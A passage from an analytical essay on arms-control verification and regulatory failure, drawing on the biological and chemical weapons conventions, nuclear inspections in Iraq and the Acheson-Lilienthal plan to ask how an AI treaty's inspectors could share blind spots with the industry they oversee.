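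A simplified version of their model shows how a deal becomes impossible. Suppose an agreement would save two states 10 units of cost, and the inspecting state can offer all of it to the other as a reward for compliance. The other state could try to arm in secret, which costs 1 and has a 10% chance of producing a weapon worth 40, for an expected gain of 3. It loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because the weapon then becomes visible, or if inspectors discover the attempt first. The expected loss cancels out the gain when the total chance of exposure is 30%, which requires inspectors to catch about 22% of the attempts that haven't yet succeeded. If they catch fewer than that, even the full reward is too small to deter cheating.

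Now suppose the inspections also reveal secrets that make an attack worth 5 more to the inspecting state than having no agreement. That state will attack unless it keeps at least 5 of the savings. That leaves only 5 to reward the other side, and inspectors must now catch about 56% of unfinished attempts. If the secrets are worth 8, the reward falls to 2, and the other side gains by cheating even if inspectors catch every unfinished attempt.

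Coe and Vaynman tested the idea on arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker. The most successful agreements of the period limited large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself, and the two sides accepted inspections only where both thought these would reveal few secrets. Iraq obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War partly because it expected the United States to use what they learnt to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

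Politics can change how severe the problem is. Vaynman later argued in the book *Enemies in Agreement* that uncertainty caused by a new leader or social unrest can make arms control possible between enemies, according to a New Books Network summary.

AI has a severe version of this problem, because the weights, code and data that would prove compliance are also what a rival would most like to steal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes ways to check them confidentially, such as using devices vetted by both sides to intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with what the developer declared. But engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) likewise finds that the hardware a treaty would need most is the least mature. Interviews and whistleblower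 programmes could start sooner, although their effectiveness depends on how many people know about the violation and how well those people lie.

### A ban without inspectors

In biology, inspectors have trouble even recognising a violation. Most technology has both civilian and military uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma, in which states want to restrain the military use without losing the civilian one. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax for a bomb. A laboratory can destroy its stock before a visit and regrow it from a frozen vial afterwards.

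The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and possession of germ weapons, but did not create an inspectorate. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The convention was shallow for the United States, in Downs and colleagues' sense, because President Nixon had already renounced germ weapons in 1969.

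The Biological Weapons Convention should have changed Soviet behaviour a great deal, but Soviet leaders ignored it. In the early 1970s they created Biopreparat, ostensibly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, to hide much of a growing weapons programme. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. Western governments learnt how big it was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

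Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later said he had believed the Americans were running a similar programme. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found them abandoned. Other Soviet officials had different motives, and some would have cheated anyway. But a site visit led at least one senior official to give up the belief that had justified the work, and the convention had never provided for such visits.

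Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. It would have required them to declare relevant laboratories, accept visits and allow investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, saying the measures would not catch a determined cheat but would put defence secrets and confidential business information at risk. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between detecting cheating and exposing secrets. American pharmaceutical companies, which had trade secrets to protect, had also objected to routine visits.

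The Biological Weapons Convention's permanent staff, the Implementation Support Unit in Geneva, started with three people, and members agreed in 2022 to add a fourth. The unit collects annual reports on laboratories and outbreaks, but many members never send them, and it has no authority to check the ones it receives. It makes almost no judgements about compliance, so it has little opportunity to impose its blind spots on anyone.

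Members also set up a working group in 2022 to recommend ways of strengthening the convention, including verification, preferably by the end of 2025. In December 2024 the group failed to agree on a package that would have continued the work on verification and created a mechanism to review new science. It works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. The convention still has no inspectors, though the group's mandate lets it continue until the next review conference, due no later than 2027. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Such a system might find suspicious patterns in trade or laboratory records, but people would still have to inspect the laboratories in person.

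### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, but American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city. In 1980 the United States asked the Soviet Union for an explanation under the Biological Weapons Convention, and Soviet officials again blamed the meat.

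Some American scientists found that story plausible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade the Nixon administration to give up germ weapons. Their view was reasonable, because anthrax occurred among livestock in the region and people do catch it from meat. In 1988 Soviet doctors toured the United States and described the cases in detail, and Meselson again found their account plausible.

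Meselson took a team to the city in 1992 and again in 1993. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples and notes from the autopsies. These showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. The team interviewed families and survivors and mapped where the victims had been in early April. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran south from the military compound, and livestock had died in villages further along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind blew that way on 2 April. The team concluded in *Science* in 1994 that the spores had come from the compound.

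A shared blind spot may have played a part here. Scientists who had campaigned against germ weapons had reason to hope that the largest power in the treaty was keeping it, and they may have trusted Soviet colleagues more than they would have trusted Soviet generals. But those colleagues had also supplied false evidence, which would have misled many people without any such hope. There were also grounds to doubt American intelligence. In the same decade, the US government accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins that fell on South-East Asia as "yellow rain", and Meselson and others showed that samples of it were bee droppings.

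Meselson changed his mind and reached the right answer once he could talk to families and see tissue samples himself. His training and sympathies were the same as before, which is a reason to worry at least as much about what AI inspectors are allowed to examine as about what they believe when they arrive. But Meselson also had to want to go, and an expert who considers a case closed may never ask for the samples.

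### A ban with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has about 500 staff in The Hague. Members must declare their weapons, their former weapons factories, and civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. Inspectors compare these declarations with what they find. Eight members declared weapons, and inspectors monitored the destruction of their stockpiles. The United States was the last to finish destroying its weapons, in July 2023, sixteen years after the original deadline. The OPCW then confirmed that every declared stockpile had been destroyed.

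Some of this destruction might have happened without the convention. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, and the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1990 to make deep cuts. India is better evidence for the treaty, because it had denied having chemical weapons and then declared a stockpile after joining. The inspections also meant that each side didn't have to take the other's word that thousands of tonnes of nerve agent had been destroyed.

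Chemical companies helped design the inspection system of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Their trade associations advised negotiators during the 1980s, and companies opened plants for trial inspections, which helped the negotiators work out how inspectors could check a factory without learning its trade secrets. In 1997 the main American association lobbied the Senate to ratify the convention, partly because its members would otherwise have faced trade restrictions. So people from a regulated industry can improve oversight. But these companies had almost nothing to lose from the ban itself, because chemical weapons were a negligible part of their business, whereas frontier AI developers would be advising on limits to their main product.

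Despite all this expertise, the rules had gaps. The convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, but routine declarations and inspections follow lists of particular substances. The lists left out the Novichok nerve agents, although Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the Soviet programme, had revealed their existence in 1992. Members added them in 2019, the year after someone used one to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. Some governments may have known about the agents and kept quiet to avoid spreading knowledge of how to make them, so the omission was not necessarily a blind spot. Still, an inspector following the lists would have had no reason to look for them.

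A member that suspects another of hiding something can demand a challenge inspection at any site on short notice, and the accused state has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one. An accuser may have to reveal its intelligence sources, and if the inspectors find nothing, a guilty state may appear innocent. The threat of an inspection might deter some cheating, but nobody knows how inspectors and governments would handle a real case.

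Syria tested the convention much harder. It joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy within roughly a year. The OPCW's experts soon found gaps in the declaration and kept asking about them. International investigators later concluded that government forces had continued to use chemical weapons after Syria joined, including sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and chlorine at Douma in 2018.

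The investigators identified the attackers, but in 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the joint UN–OPCW body they worked for. OPCW members then gave the organisation its own power to identify attackers, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, a mild penalty for gassing civilians. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that there might be more than 100 sites to examine. Better judgement among its staff would have changed little in this case, since they had already doubted Syria's declaration for a decade.

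### Nuclear treaties in 2026

Governments can also lose the will to maintain treaties that have far more elaborate inspections. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 after Russia violated it. In 2020 it left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights, and Russia left a year later. In 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, one of the last binding agreements between the two countries, as the Dutch think tank HCSS (2024) recounts.

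New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, the kind that can reach the other's homeland, and had allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, so by the time the treaty expired, the two governments had relied on their own intelligence for almost six years.

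The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American defence think tank, blames such failures partly on the people who run arms control. NIPP (2026) argues that Washington wants to protect the negotiating process, so it hesitates to act on violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The intermediate-range treaty gives this some support. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile, but it took five more years to leave the treaty, and detecting violations quickly achieves little when governments respond this slowly.

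Waiting also gave diplomats time to seek a remedy and win over NATO allies, who eventually backed the American position. But NIPP has identified a possible blind spot unrelated to industry. Officials who spend their careers building agreements may find it hard to admit that one has failed. The staff of a body running an AI treaty could have the same difficulty, even if it never hired anyone from an AI company.

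*Our WMD treaties are working*, an article from before most of these departures, argues instead that agreements on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons have curbed their spread and use. One of its examples was the Iran nuclear agreement, which the United States abandoned in 2018. The withdrawal does not refute the claim that the agreement worked while it lasted, but it shows how little good inspections protect an agreement from a change of government.

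The ban on nuclear tests is also under strain. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never taken effect, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and President Trump said in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with others. Speakers at the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* on arms control after New START discussed the danger that testing might resume and looked for possible agreements between the United States and China, or among all five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises.

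The NPT has no expiry date, and its inspectors still work in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. In return, the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but since February no treaty has limited the two largest arsenals.

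## How much did nuclear control depend on its inspectors and officials?

The people who first planned international nuclear control thought staffing was one of its hardest problems. In January 1946 the US State Department asked five consultants for a policy to take to the United Nations. The chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, and the group included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wartime director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The other three were executives of General Electric, the chemical company Monsanto and a telephone company, so industry helped shape the plan. All five concluded that inspection alone could not protect anyone from atomic war (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* is better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the official who oversaw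 the work.

### Why inspectors would not know enough

Most of the steps from uranium ore to a power station are also steps toward a bomb. If countries may run mines and reactors for peaceful purposes, a reactor is not in itself a violation, so an inspector who finds one has to work out what its operators intend to do with it.

To detect cheating, inspectors must know at least as much as the operators. A government that plans to cheat will hide the discoveries that make cheating possible, and the consultants pointed out in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that nobody can search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of. The consultants also expected a body that only policed others to fall behind quickly, because it would do no research of its own.

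They then asked who would take such a job. Inspectors would spend their days auditing accounts and looking for bad faith, with "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". The work would also need many inspectors. One estimate was 300 for a single diffusion plant, a factory that concentrates the form of uranium that bombs need. Inspectors would have to question employees of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The consultants thought that Americans would resent this as much as anyone, and that the resentment would wear down the inspectors' morale and loyalty.

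*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* therefore proposed handing the dangerous work itself to an international Atomic Development Authority. The Authority would control the world's uranium, run the enrichment plants and the most dangerous reactors, and license countries to operate safer ones. Able scientists would join for the research, so the people making the discoveries would also be checking on others. Engineers would visit licensed power stations mainly to give technical advice, and the consultants expected them to notice more than official inspectors would.

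Ownership would also make violations easier to recognise. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine is illegal, whatever its stated purpose. The plan thus tried to recruit staff with better judgement and to reduce how much depended on that judgement. A treaty can do the second without the first by banning an activity outright, with no need for a body to carry it out. But in 1946 a ban would have meant giving up atomic power before it had been tried, which hardly anyone wanted.

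The claim about recruitment was a guess. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called it a reasonable hope, and the only available comparison was the wartime bomb project, which had attracted brilliant people in exceptional circumstances.

### What it costs to let the overseer build

Under the plan, the Authority would have had a stake in the technology it oversaw. It would have promoted atomic energy as well as guarding against its misuse, and the consultants wanted the same staff to do both. It would also have done research on atomic explosives, because the consultants thought only the best-informed body could decide which activities were dangerous. A UN organ would have supervised the Authority, much as committees of Congress supervise American agencies. But nobody in that organ would have known as much as the Authority, so the consultants' objection to ignorant inspectors would have applied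 to the supervisors too.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report shows how able insiders can be wrong together. It proposed letting countries run some reactors themselves and relied on denaturing to make this safe. Denaturing meant mixing plutonium or uranium with other forms of the same element, which was supposed to make it unsuitable for bombs. The report did warn that better weapon designs might change this. Denaturing turned out to be a poor safeguard for plutonium, and in 1962 the United States exploded a device made with the lower-grade plutonium that power reactors can produce. If the international authority proposed in the report had kept to the original assumption, it could have leased countries material for a bomb.

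Nobody found out whether it would have caught the mistake. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch added a demand for certain punishment of violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Five days after Baruch's presentation, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed banning the bomb before discussing controls and refused to give up the veto, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The United States would not surrender its bombs until controls existed. In December a UN commission approved the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the approval had no effect because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council.

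In August 1945, months before the consultants met, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's later view that Stalin would never have given up the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the plan's failure overdetermined, because the two governments distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. Better staffing could not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe also note that governments controlled and paid for nuclear technology in its early decades, whereas private companies build most AI. An Authority for AI would first have to take over or shut down some of the world's most valuable businesses.

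### Promoting and regulating in one agency

The United States soon had something like the Authority at home. In 1946 Congress gave the new Atomic Energy Commission a near monopoly on nuclear technology, and Lilienthal became its first chairman. Congress let private companies into the field in 1954, after which the commission had to build weapons, promote nuclear power and protect the public from it. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, an official history, conclude that these jobs proved incompatible in a single agency. Promotion was urgent because Washington feared losing a "nuclear power race" to the Soviet Union. Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the great hazard was that unnecessary regulation would kill the new industry at birth.

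Reactor designs were too new and varied for universal standards, so the commission judged each application separately. The chairman of its panel of outside safety experts told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment". That year the panel had reservations about a reactor planned for Lake Erie near Detroit, a fast breeder designed to produce more fuel than it used. The commissioners let construction go ahead anyway. Congress responded in 1957 by requiring the panel's reports to be made public. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, but this caused no serious harm outside the plant.

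The commission employed many people who could see hazards. In 1972 it held hearings on emergency cooling, the systems meant to flood a reactor's core with water if a pipe breaks. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* quotes testimony from Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the commission. Ford said he was astonished by how many scientists at the government's own laboratories held views close to his. As an opponent of the commission, he had reason to overstate their agreement, but some of those scientists also voiced their doubts at the hearings.

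Experts who questioned reactor safety could put their careers at risk. Alvin Weinberg, who directed the government's Oak Ridge laboratory, later recalled a powerful congressman telling him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time for him to leave nuclear energy. Weinberg lost his post in 1973. An organisation can develop a blind spot this way even if many of its experts see the hazard, because those who raise it leave or learn to keep quiet.

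The commission tightened its cooling rules at the end of 1973. Later experiments suggested that the cooling systems worked better than the critics had feared, so the commission may have been closer to the truth about the physics. But it did not have those results when it dismissed their doubts.

In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. It gave the regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975. The split ended the conflict between the two duties, but much of the regulatory staff moved to the new agency and brought many of their habits with them. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential inquiry found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the agency. Japan did not separate promotion from regulation until after the Fukushima disaster.

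### Why inspectors missed Iraq's bomb programme

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, still has both tasks under its statute: to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help serves no military purpose. Separate departments handle them under one director general. The tasks may conflict. In 2014 Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that countries receiving the agency's help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek weapons, although a country that wants a bomb also has more reason to ask for such help.

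Unlike the Authority proposed in the 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal report, the International Atomic Energy Agency does not own the plants it checks. According to a history of the report by the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American weapons plant at Oak Ridge, the agency relies on the methods the report rejected. The agency has a few hundred inspectors for the whole world, about as many as the report's consultants wanted for one plant.

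Before 1991, safeguards were mostly bookkeeping. A country declared its nuclear material, and inspectors checked the declaration by counting items, taking measurements, fixing seals and reviewing camera footage. For each plant they calculated

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

Nuclear inspectors aimed to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb, which the International Atomic Energy Agency puts at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. At a big plant, even bookkeeping takes judgement. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, and somebody has to decide whether an apparent loss of 20 kg is theft or measurement error.

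Inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, near Baghdad, and checked reactor fuel in a few declared buildings. Elsewhere on the site, scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, inspectors found all the declared fuel in place, but Iraq had already begun a secret project to turn it into a weapon.

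The inspectors' legal mandate explains much of this failure. Routine inspections covered agreed points at declared sites, so an inspector had no right to enter the next building. After the Gulf War the Security Council let inspectors go anywhere in Iraq, and within months they uncovered a programme that employed thousands of people.

The outlook of inspectors and officials also mattered. The standard agreement let the agency make special inspections at other locations if it was not satisfied with a country's information, but it had never used this power to look for a hidden site. Roger Richter, an inspector who resigned in 1981, told a US Senate committee that the agency did accounting and did not look for secret work. In 1990 its head of safeguards, Jon Jennekens, called Iraq's cooperation exemplary. But member governments had wanted an unobtrusive inspectorate, so it is hard to say how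 much of this caution came from the staff.

North Korea is a rough comparison, because it had the same kind of agreement as Iraq. In 1992 the agency found that North Korean plutonium samples did not match the government's account, and in February 1993 it demanded special inspections of two undeclared sites. North Korea refused. The agency had long had the power to make such demands, though its board had since reaffirmed it. The experience in Iraq had made officials and governments more willing to use that power, and the United States now supplied satellite photographs.

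A technical assumption had also helped to hide Iraq's programme. Iraq was enriching uranium with calutrons, huge electromagnetic machines that the United States had used at Y-12 during the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. Few Western experts expected anyone to use them again. Inspectors who walked through a calutron plant at Tarmiya in May 1991 could not tell what it was for, and a veteran of the wartime project helped to identify the equipment from photographs. Intelligence agencies with far more money had also missed the programme. The 1946 consultants had worried about factories built on unknown principles, but Iraq's plant used one that experts already knew and had dismissed.

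Some accounts also say that Iraq learnt to deceive inspectors from Iraqis who had worked at the agency. Khidhir Hamza, a nuclear scientist who left Iraq in the 1990s, made this claim, and it is plausible because the agency recruits from its member states. But Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes before he defected, called Hamza a professional liar, and Hamza's warnings before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had an active nuclear programme proved false. Iraq could have found the main weakness without inside help, because the agency's published standard agreement showed which sites it covered.

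The Additional Protocol, which the agency's board approved in 1997, widened the mandate. Countries that accept it must also declare uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, and related research. Inspectors can visit more places, usually on 24 hours' notice, and can wipe surfaces to collect microscopic traces of nuclear material. More than 140 countries have brought a protocol into force, but joining is voluntary.

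The wider mandate made the agency depend more on its staff's judgement. Inspectors counting fuel rods should all get the same number, but analysts weighing satellite pictures, trade records and scientific papers may disagree about whether a country is hiding something. Russia has complained that this approach leaves room for subjective and political judgements. The risk is real, but an agency that only counted material would miss another hidden programme like the one at Tuwaitha.

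### When rivals supplied the experts

Superpower arms control is better evidence for the value of insiders. In a 1992 study, the political scientist Emanuel Adler traced much of it to a small community of American strategists and scientists, many of whom had worked on weapons or war plans. In the late 1950s they developed the idea that enemies could limit their weapons to make a surprise attack less tempting. Some later advised the Kennedy administration, and others discussed their ideas with Soviet scientists at private conferences.

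One of those ideas was that missile defences were dangerous, because they would push the other side to build more missiles and might tempt the protected side to strike first. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected this when President Johnson put it to him in 1967, but five years later the two governments signed a treaty limiting such defences. Adler gives the shared ideas much of the credit, though missile defences were also expensive and worked badly. His study shows that shared beliefs can help rivals agree. Mistaken beliefs could have the same effect, and some strategists never accepted that defences were dangerous.

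Weapons scientists also helped settle a dispute over whether the Soviet Union had broken a 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. American officials accused it of exceeding the limit, but some seismologists thought the officials were misreading the seismic data. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country's scientists measured an explosion at the other's test site. They put a cable in the ground near the bomb, timed how fast the shock wave crushed it, and compared the result with seismic readings. The work helped the governments agree on new verification rules, and the treaty took effect in 1990. People who had never worked on bombs would have struggled to design the measurement or to know which secrets it might reveal.

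The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 used rival experts on a larger scale. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and each inspected the other's sites. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals, and a Soviet team lived beside a plant in Utah. Votkinsk still made a permitted missile with a stage that resembled part of a banned one, so the Americans measured what left the factory and could look inside a few canisters each year.

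These inspectors had the technical knowledge that the 1946 consultants wanted, but they worked for the adversary and gained nothing from overlooking a violation. They could still share a technical misconception with the people they watched, as nuclear experts did about calutrons. They might also be too quick to accuse, although a treaty can limit the damage by giving them lengths and weights to check. In March 1990 the Soviets shipped missiles from Votkinsk before the Americans could X-ray the canisters. The inspectors objected, and the two governments negotiated a solution.

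The arrangement worked because each side had its own experts and could inspect the other. The equivalent in AI would put Chinese engineers in an American data centre and American engineers in a Chinese one, close to the secrets each side most wants to protect. The missile inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, several years before Russia tested the missile that violated it.

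## How does a shared blind spot differ from capture, bribery and incompetence?

The experts who overlooked Iraq's calutrons had nothing to gain from an Iraqi bomb. They had learnt that the machines were obsolete, and so had most of the people who might have corrected them. Regulators can also miss a hazard because a company has bribed them, because they admire the people they regulate, or because they don't understand the technology. These failures look much alike from the outside because nobody raises the alarm, but they have different causes, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

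### When officials gain from helping an industry

In regulatory capture, a regulated industry bends regulation towards its own interest and away from the public's. The classic account is a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler, although he never used the phrase there, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Stigler argued that regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A state can hand out money or keep competitors out of a market, so companies have good reason to seek its favour. If a rule costs each citizen a few pence but earns one industry millions, only the industry has a reason to pay for lobbyists.

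Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, mentions several ways companies can buy influence: bribes, agency budgets that depend on the regulated firms, support for legislators who then put pressure on the agency, and the prospect of a better-paid job in the industry. Somebody gets something in return each time, so an investigator can look for the payment. Kwak adds that a regulator who sides with one group out of self-interest would still accept a better offer from another. A better offer doesn't remove a blind spot, because an inspector who fails to recognise a calutron cannot report it, however much they are paid.

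ProMarket praises Stigler's article but says he overclaimed, and agencies do sometimes defy the companies they regulate. A decision that pleases a company doesn't prove capture either. In 1992 a Californian, Barbara Smiley, sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. While the case was in the courts, the federal regulator of national banks proposed a rule that counted late fees as interest. Under that rule, Citibank's late fees had to comply only with the law of South Dakota, where it had based its card business. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator. Although this looks like a favour to a bank, Kwak acknowledges that the officials could have believed that sparing banks fifty different sets of rules would make credit cheaper. Shapiro, in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, regards the regulation of BP's Deepwater Horizon oil rig as a fairly clear case of capture but warns that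 other cases are harder to diagnose.

### When an industry supplies the facts

Officials who want nothing from a company still need information. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how companies can gain control of a decision by overwhelming an agency with documents. American law requires an agency to consider everything submitted about a proposed rule and sets no limit on length, so a company can send as many technical reports as it likes. Public-interest groups that lack the resources to read them drop out, sometimes partway through the process. The agency is then left facing a single well-prepared party that can credibly threaten to sue.

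Wagner calls this information capture, and she stresses that it works even on officials determined to resist it. It can also happen when no company intends it. Secrecy has a similar effect because it also makes important information harder to find.

Better information fixes failures caused by poor information, but it may not fix a blind spot. Tissue samples changed Matthew Meselson's mind about the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, but an investigator with a blind spot about inhaled anthrax could have looked at the same samples and seen nothing unusual.

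### When officials identify with an industry

Cultural capture works through shared identity, status and social ties, without bribes or promises of jobs. Kwak argues that regulators more readily accept an argument from people who seem to belong to their own group, who have higher status, or whom they meet socially. He describes a 2010 visit by staff setting up a new consumer-protection agency to a large financial institution. An executive mistook an employee of the bank's regulator for one of the visitors and introduced himself. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

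Much of the evidence for the mechanism comes from laboratories. In one experiment, researchers labelled some people "stars", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz but effectively at random. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. But students dividing small sums are in a very different position from officials writing bank rules. Kwak wrote in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013) that he had struggled to distinguish cultural capture from plain ideology, and in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) he conceded that it is hard to prove. In *Cultural Capture Among Regulators*, Chesterfield, Reader and Gillespie (2025) reviewed 39 studies and found seven different descriptions of the phenomenon. They proposed 33 behaviours that researchers could look for, which should help, but researchers still have to show that those behaviours change decisions.

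A shared blind spot can exist without ties to the industry or sympathy for it. Two engineers who learnt from the same textbook may overlook the same hazard, even if one of them dislikes the industry and has never met anybody from it. Friendships in the industry may make the mistaken belief harder to give up. An engineer who moves from an AI company to a regulator may bring both the training and the friendships, so an observer may not be able to tell which caused an oversight.

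### When doubts go unspoken or skill is lacking

In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis described how members of a close-knit group can value agreement so much that they stop voicing doubts. One of his main examples was the Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba by CIA-trained exiles. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, had opposed the plan in private memos but said little in the meetings, and later reproached himself for it. Janis thought largely the same group did better in the missile crisis of 1962, after Kennedy changed how it worked, partly by skipping some meetings so that his advisers could argue freely.

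Experiments since then have supported only parts of Janis's theory, and people now use the word "groupthink" for almost any collective mistake. An official inquiry listed it among the reasons the International Monetary Fund failed to foresee the 2008 financial crisis. In groupthink as Janis meant it, however, at least one member usually has a doubt that an interviewer might bring out in private, whereas people who share a blind spot may have no doubts about it.

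Incompetent regulators make mistakes that a skilled industry engineer would catch. Dickinson (2026) notes in *Law Proofing the Future* that agencies often seek industry's help for this reason. He fears that large technology companies will shape any AI-specific rules, and would rather leave most problems to general laws on harm, fraud and contracts. That would avoid some of the staffing problem. But courts mostly act after somebody has been harmed, which is too late for a disaster that affects everybody, and judges also rely on expert witnesses.

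Some regulators don't try hard enough. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, modelled private regulators that can either pay for good tests of AI systems or save the money and catch nothing. In the model, paying them a bounty for each unsafe company they catch works badly, because companies behave well when they see a capable regulator, which then has nobody to catch. It works better to pay regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have detected. This gives a lazy regulator a reason to improve, but it doesn't motivate a regulator with a blind spot that the government shares, because the government won't notice the miss and will keep paying.

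### Which remedy fits which failure

| Failure | What an investigator could look for | A remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Bribery and other capture by interest | Decisions that change when the reward changes | Prosecution, public funding, a ban on later industry jobs |
| Information capture | A record that comes almost entirely from one side | Limits on submissions, money for opposing experts |
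| Cultural capture | More trust in an argument when it comes from a friend or a star | More contact with other groups, outside review |
| Groupthink | Doubts that members express only in private | Anonymous votes, a leader who speaks last |
| Lack of skill | Mistakes that a competent practitioner would catch | Training, better pay, recruitment of experts |
| Shared blind spot | The same omission by people who trained alike but never met | Judges from other disciplines, tests that don't rely on the shared belief |

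Banning officials from taking industry jobs after they leave removes a reason to please the industry. Kwak thinks a longer ban on lobbying their old agency could also weaken the bond between regulators and the industry. Neither measure changes what officials learnt at university or in earlier jobs. If the job ban also deters the few people who understand the technology, the agency may become harder to corrupt but lose competence.

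Kwak also suggests appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the agency's view. That could work well against groupthink, since it gives somebody permission to say what others are already thinking. Whether it works against a blind spot depends on who gets the job, because a devil's advocate with the same training as everyone else may argue fiercely, but only about the hazards they all know.

### Why the WHO was slow to call COVID-19 airborne

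On 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) posted on Twitter that COVID-19 was not airborne. It said the virus spread mainly in droplets too heavy to hang in the air, so people should wash their hands and keep at least a metre apart. Less than three weeks earlier, 61 people had attended a choir rehearsal in Skagit County, Washington state. One of them had symptoms, and 52 of the others became ill, which is hard to explain if the virus travels only a metre or so.

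Lidia Morawska, a physicist who studies airborne particles, and several colleagues raised their concerns with the WHO in a video meeting in early April. In July, 239 scientists supported an open letter she had written with Donald Milton, an expert on airborne infection. The WHO then accepted that it could not rule out airborne spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. But it did not plainly use the word "airborne" for the virus on its website until December 2021.

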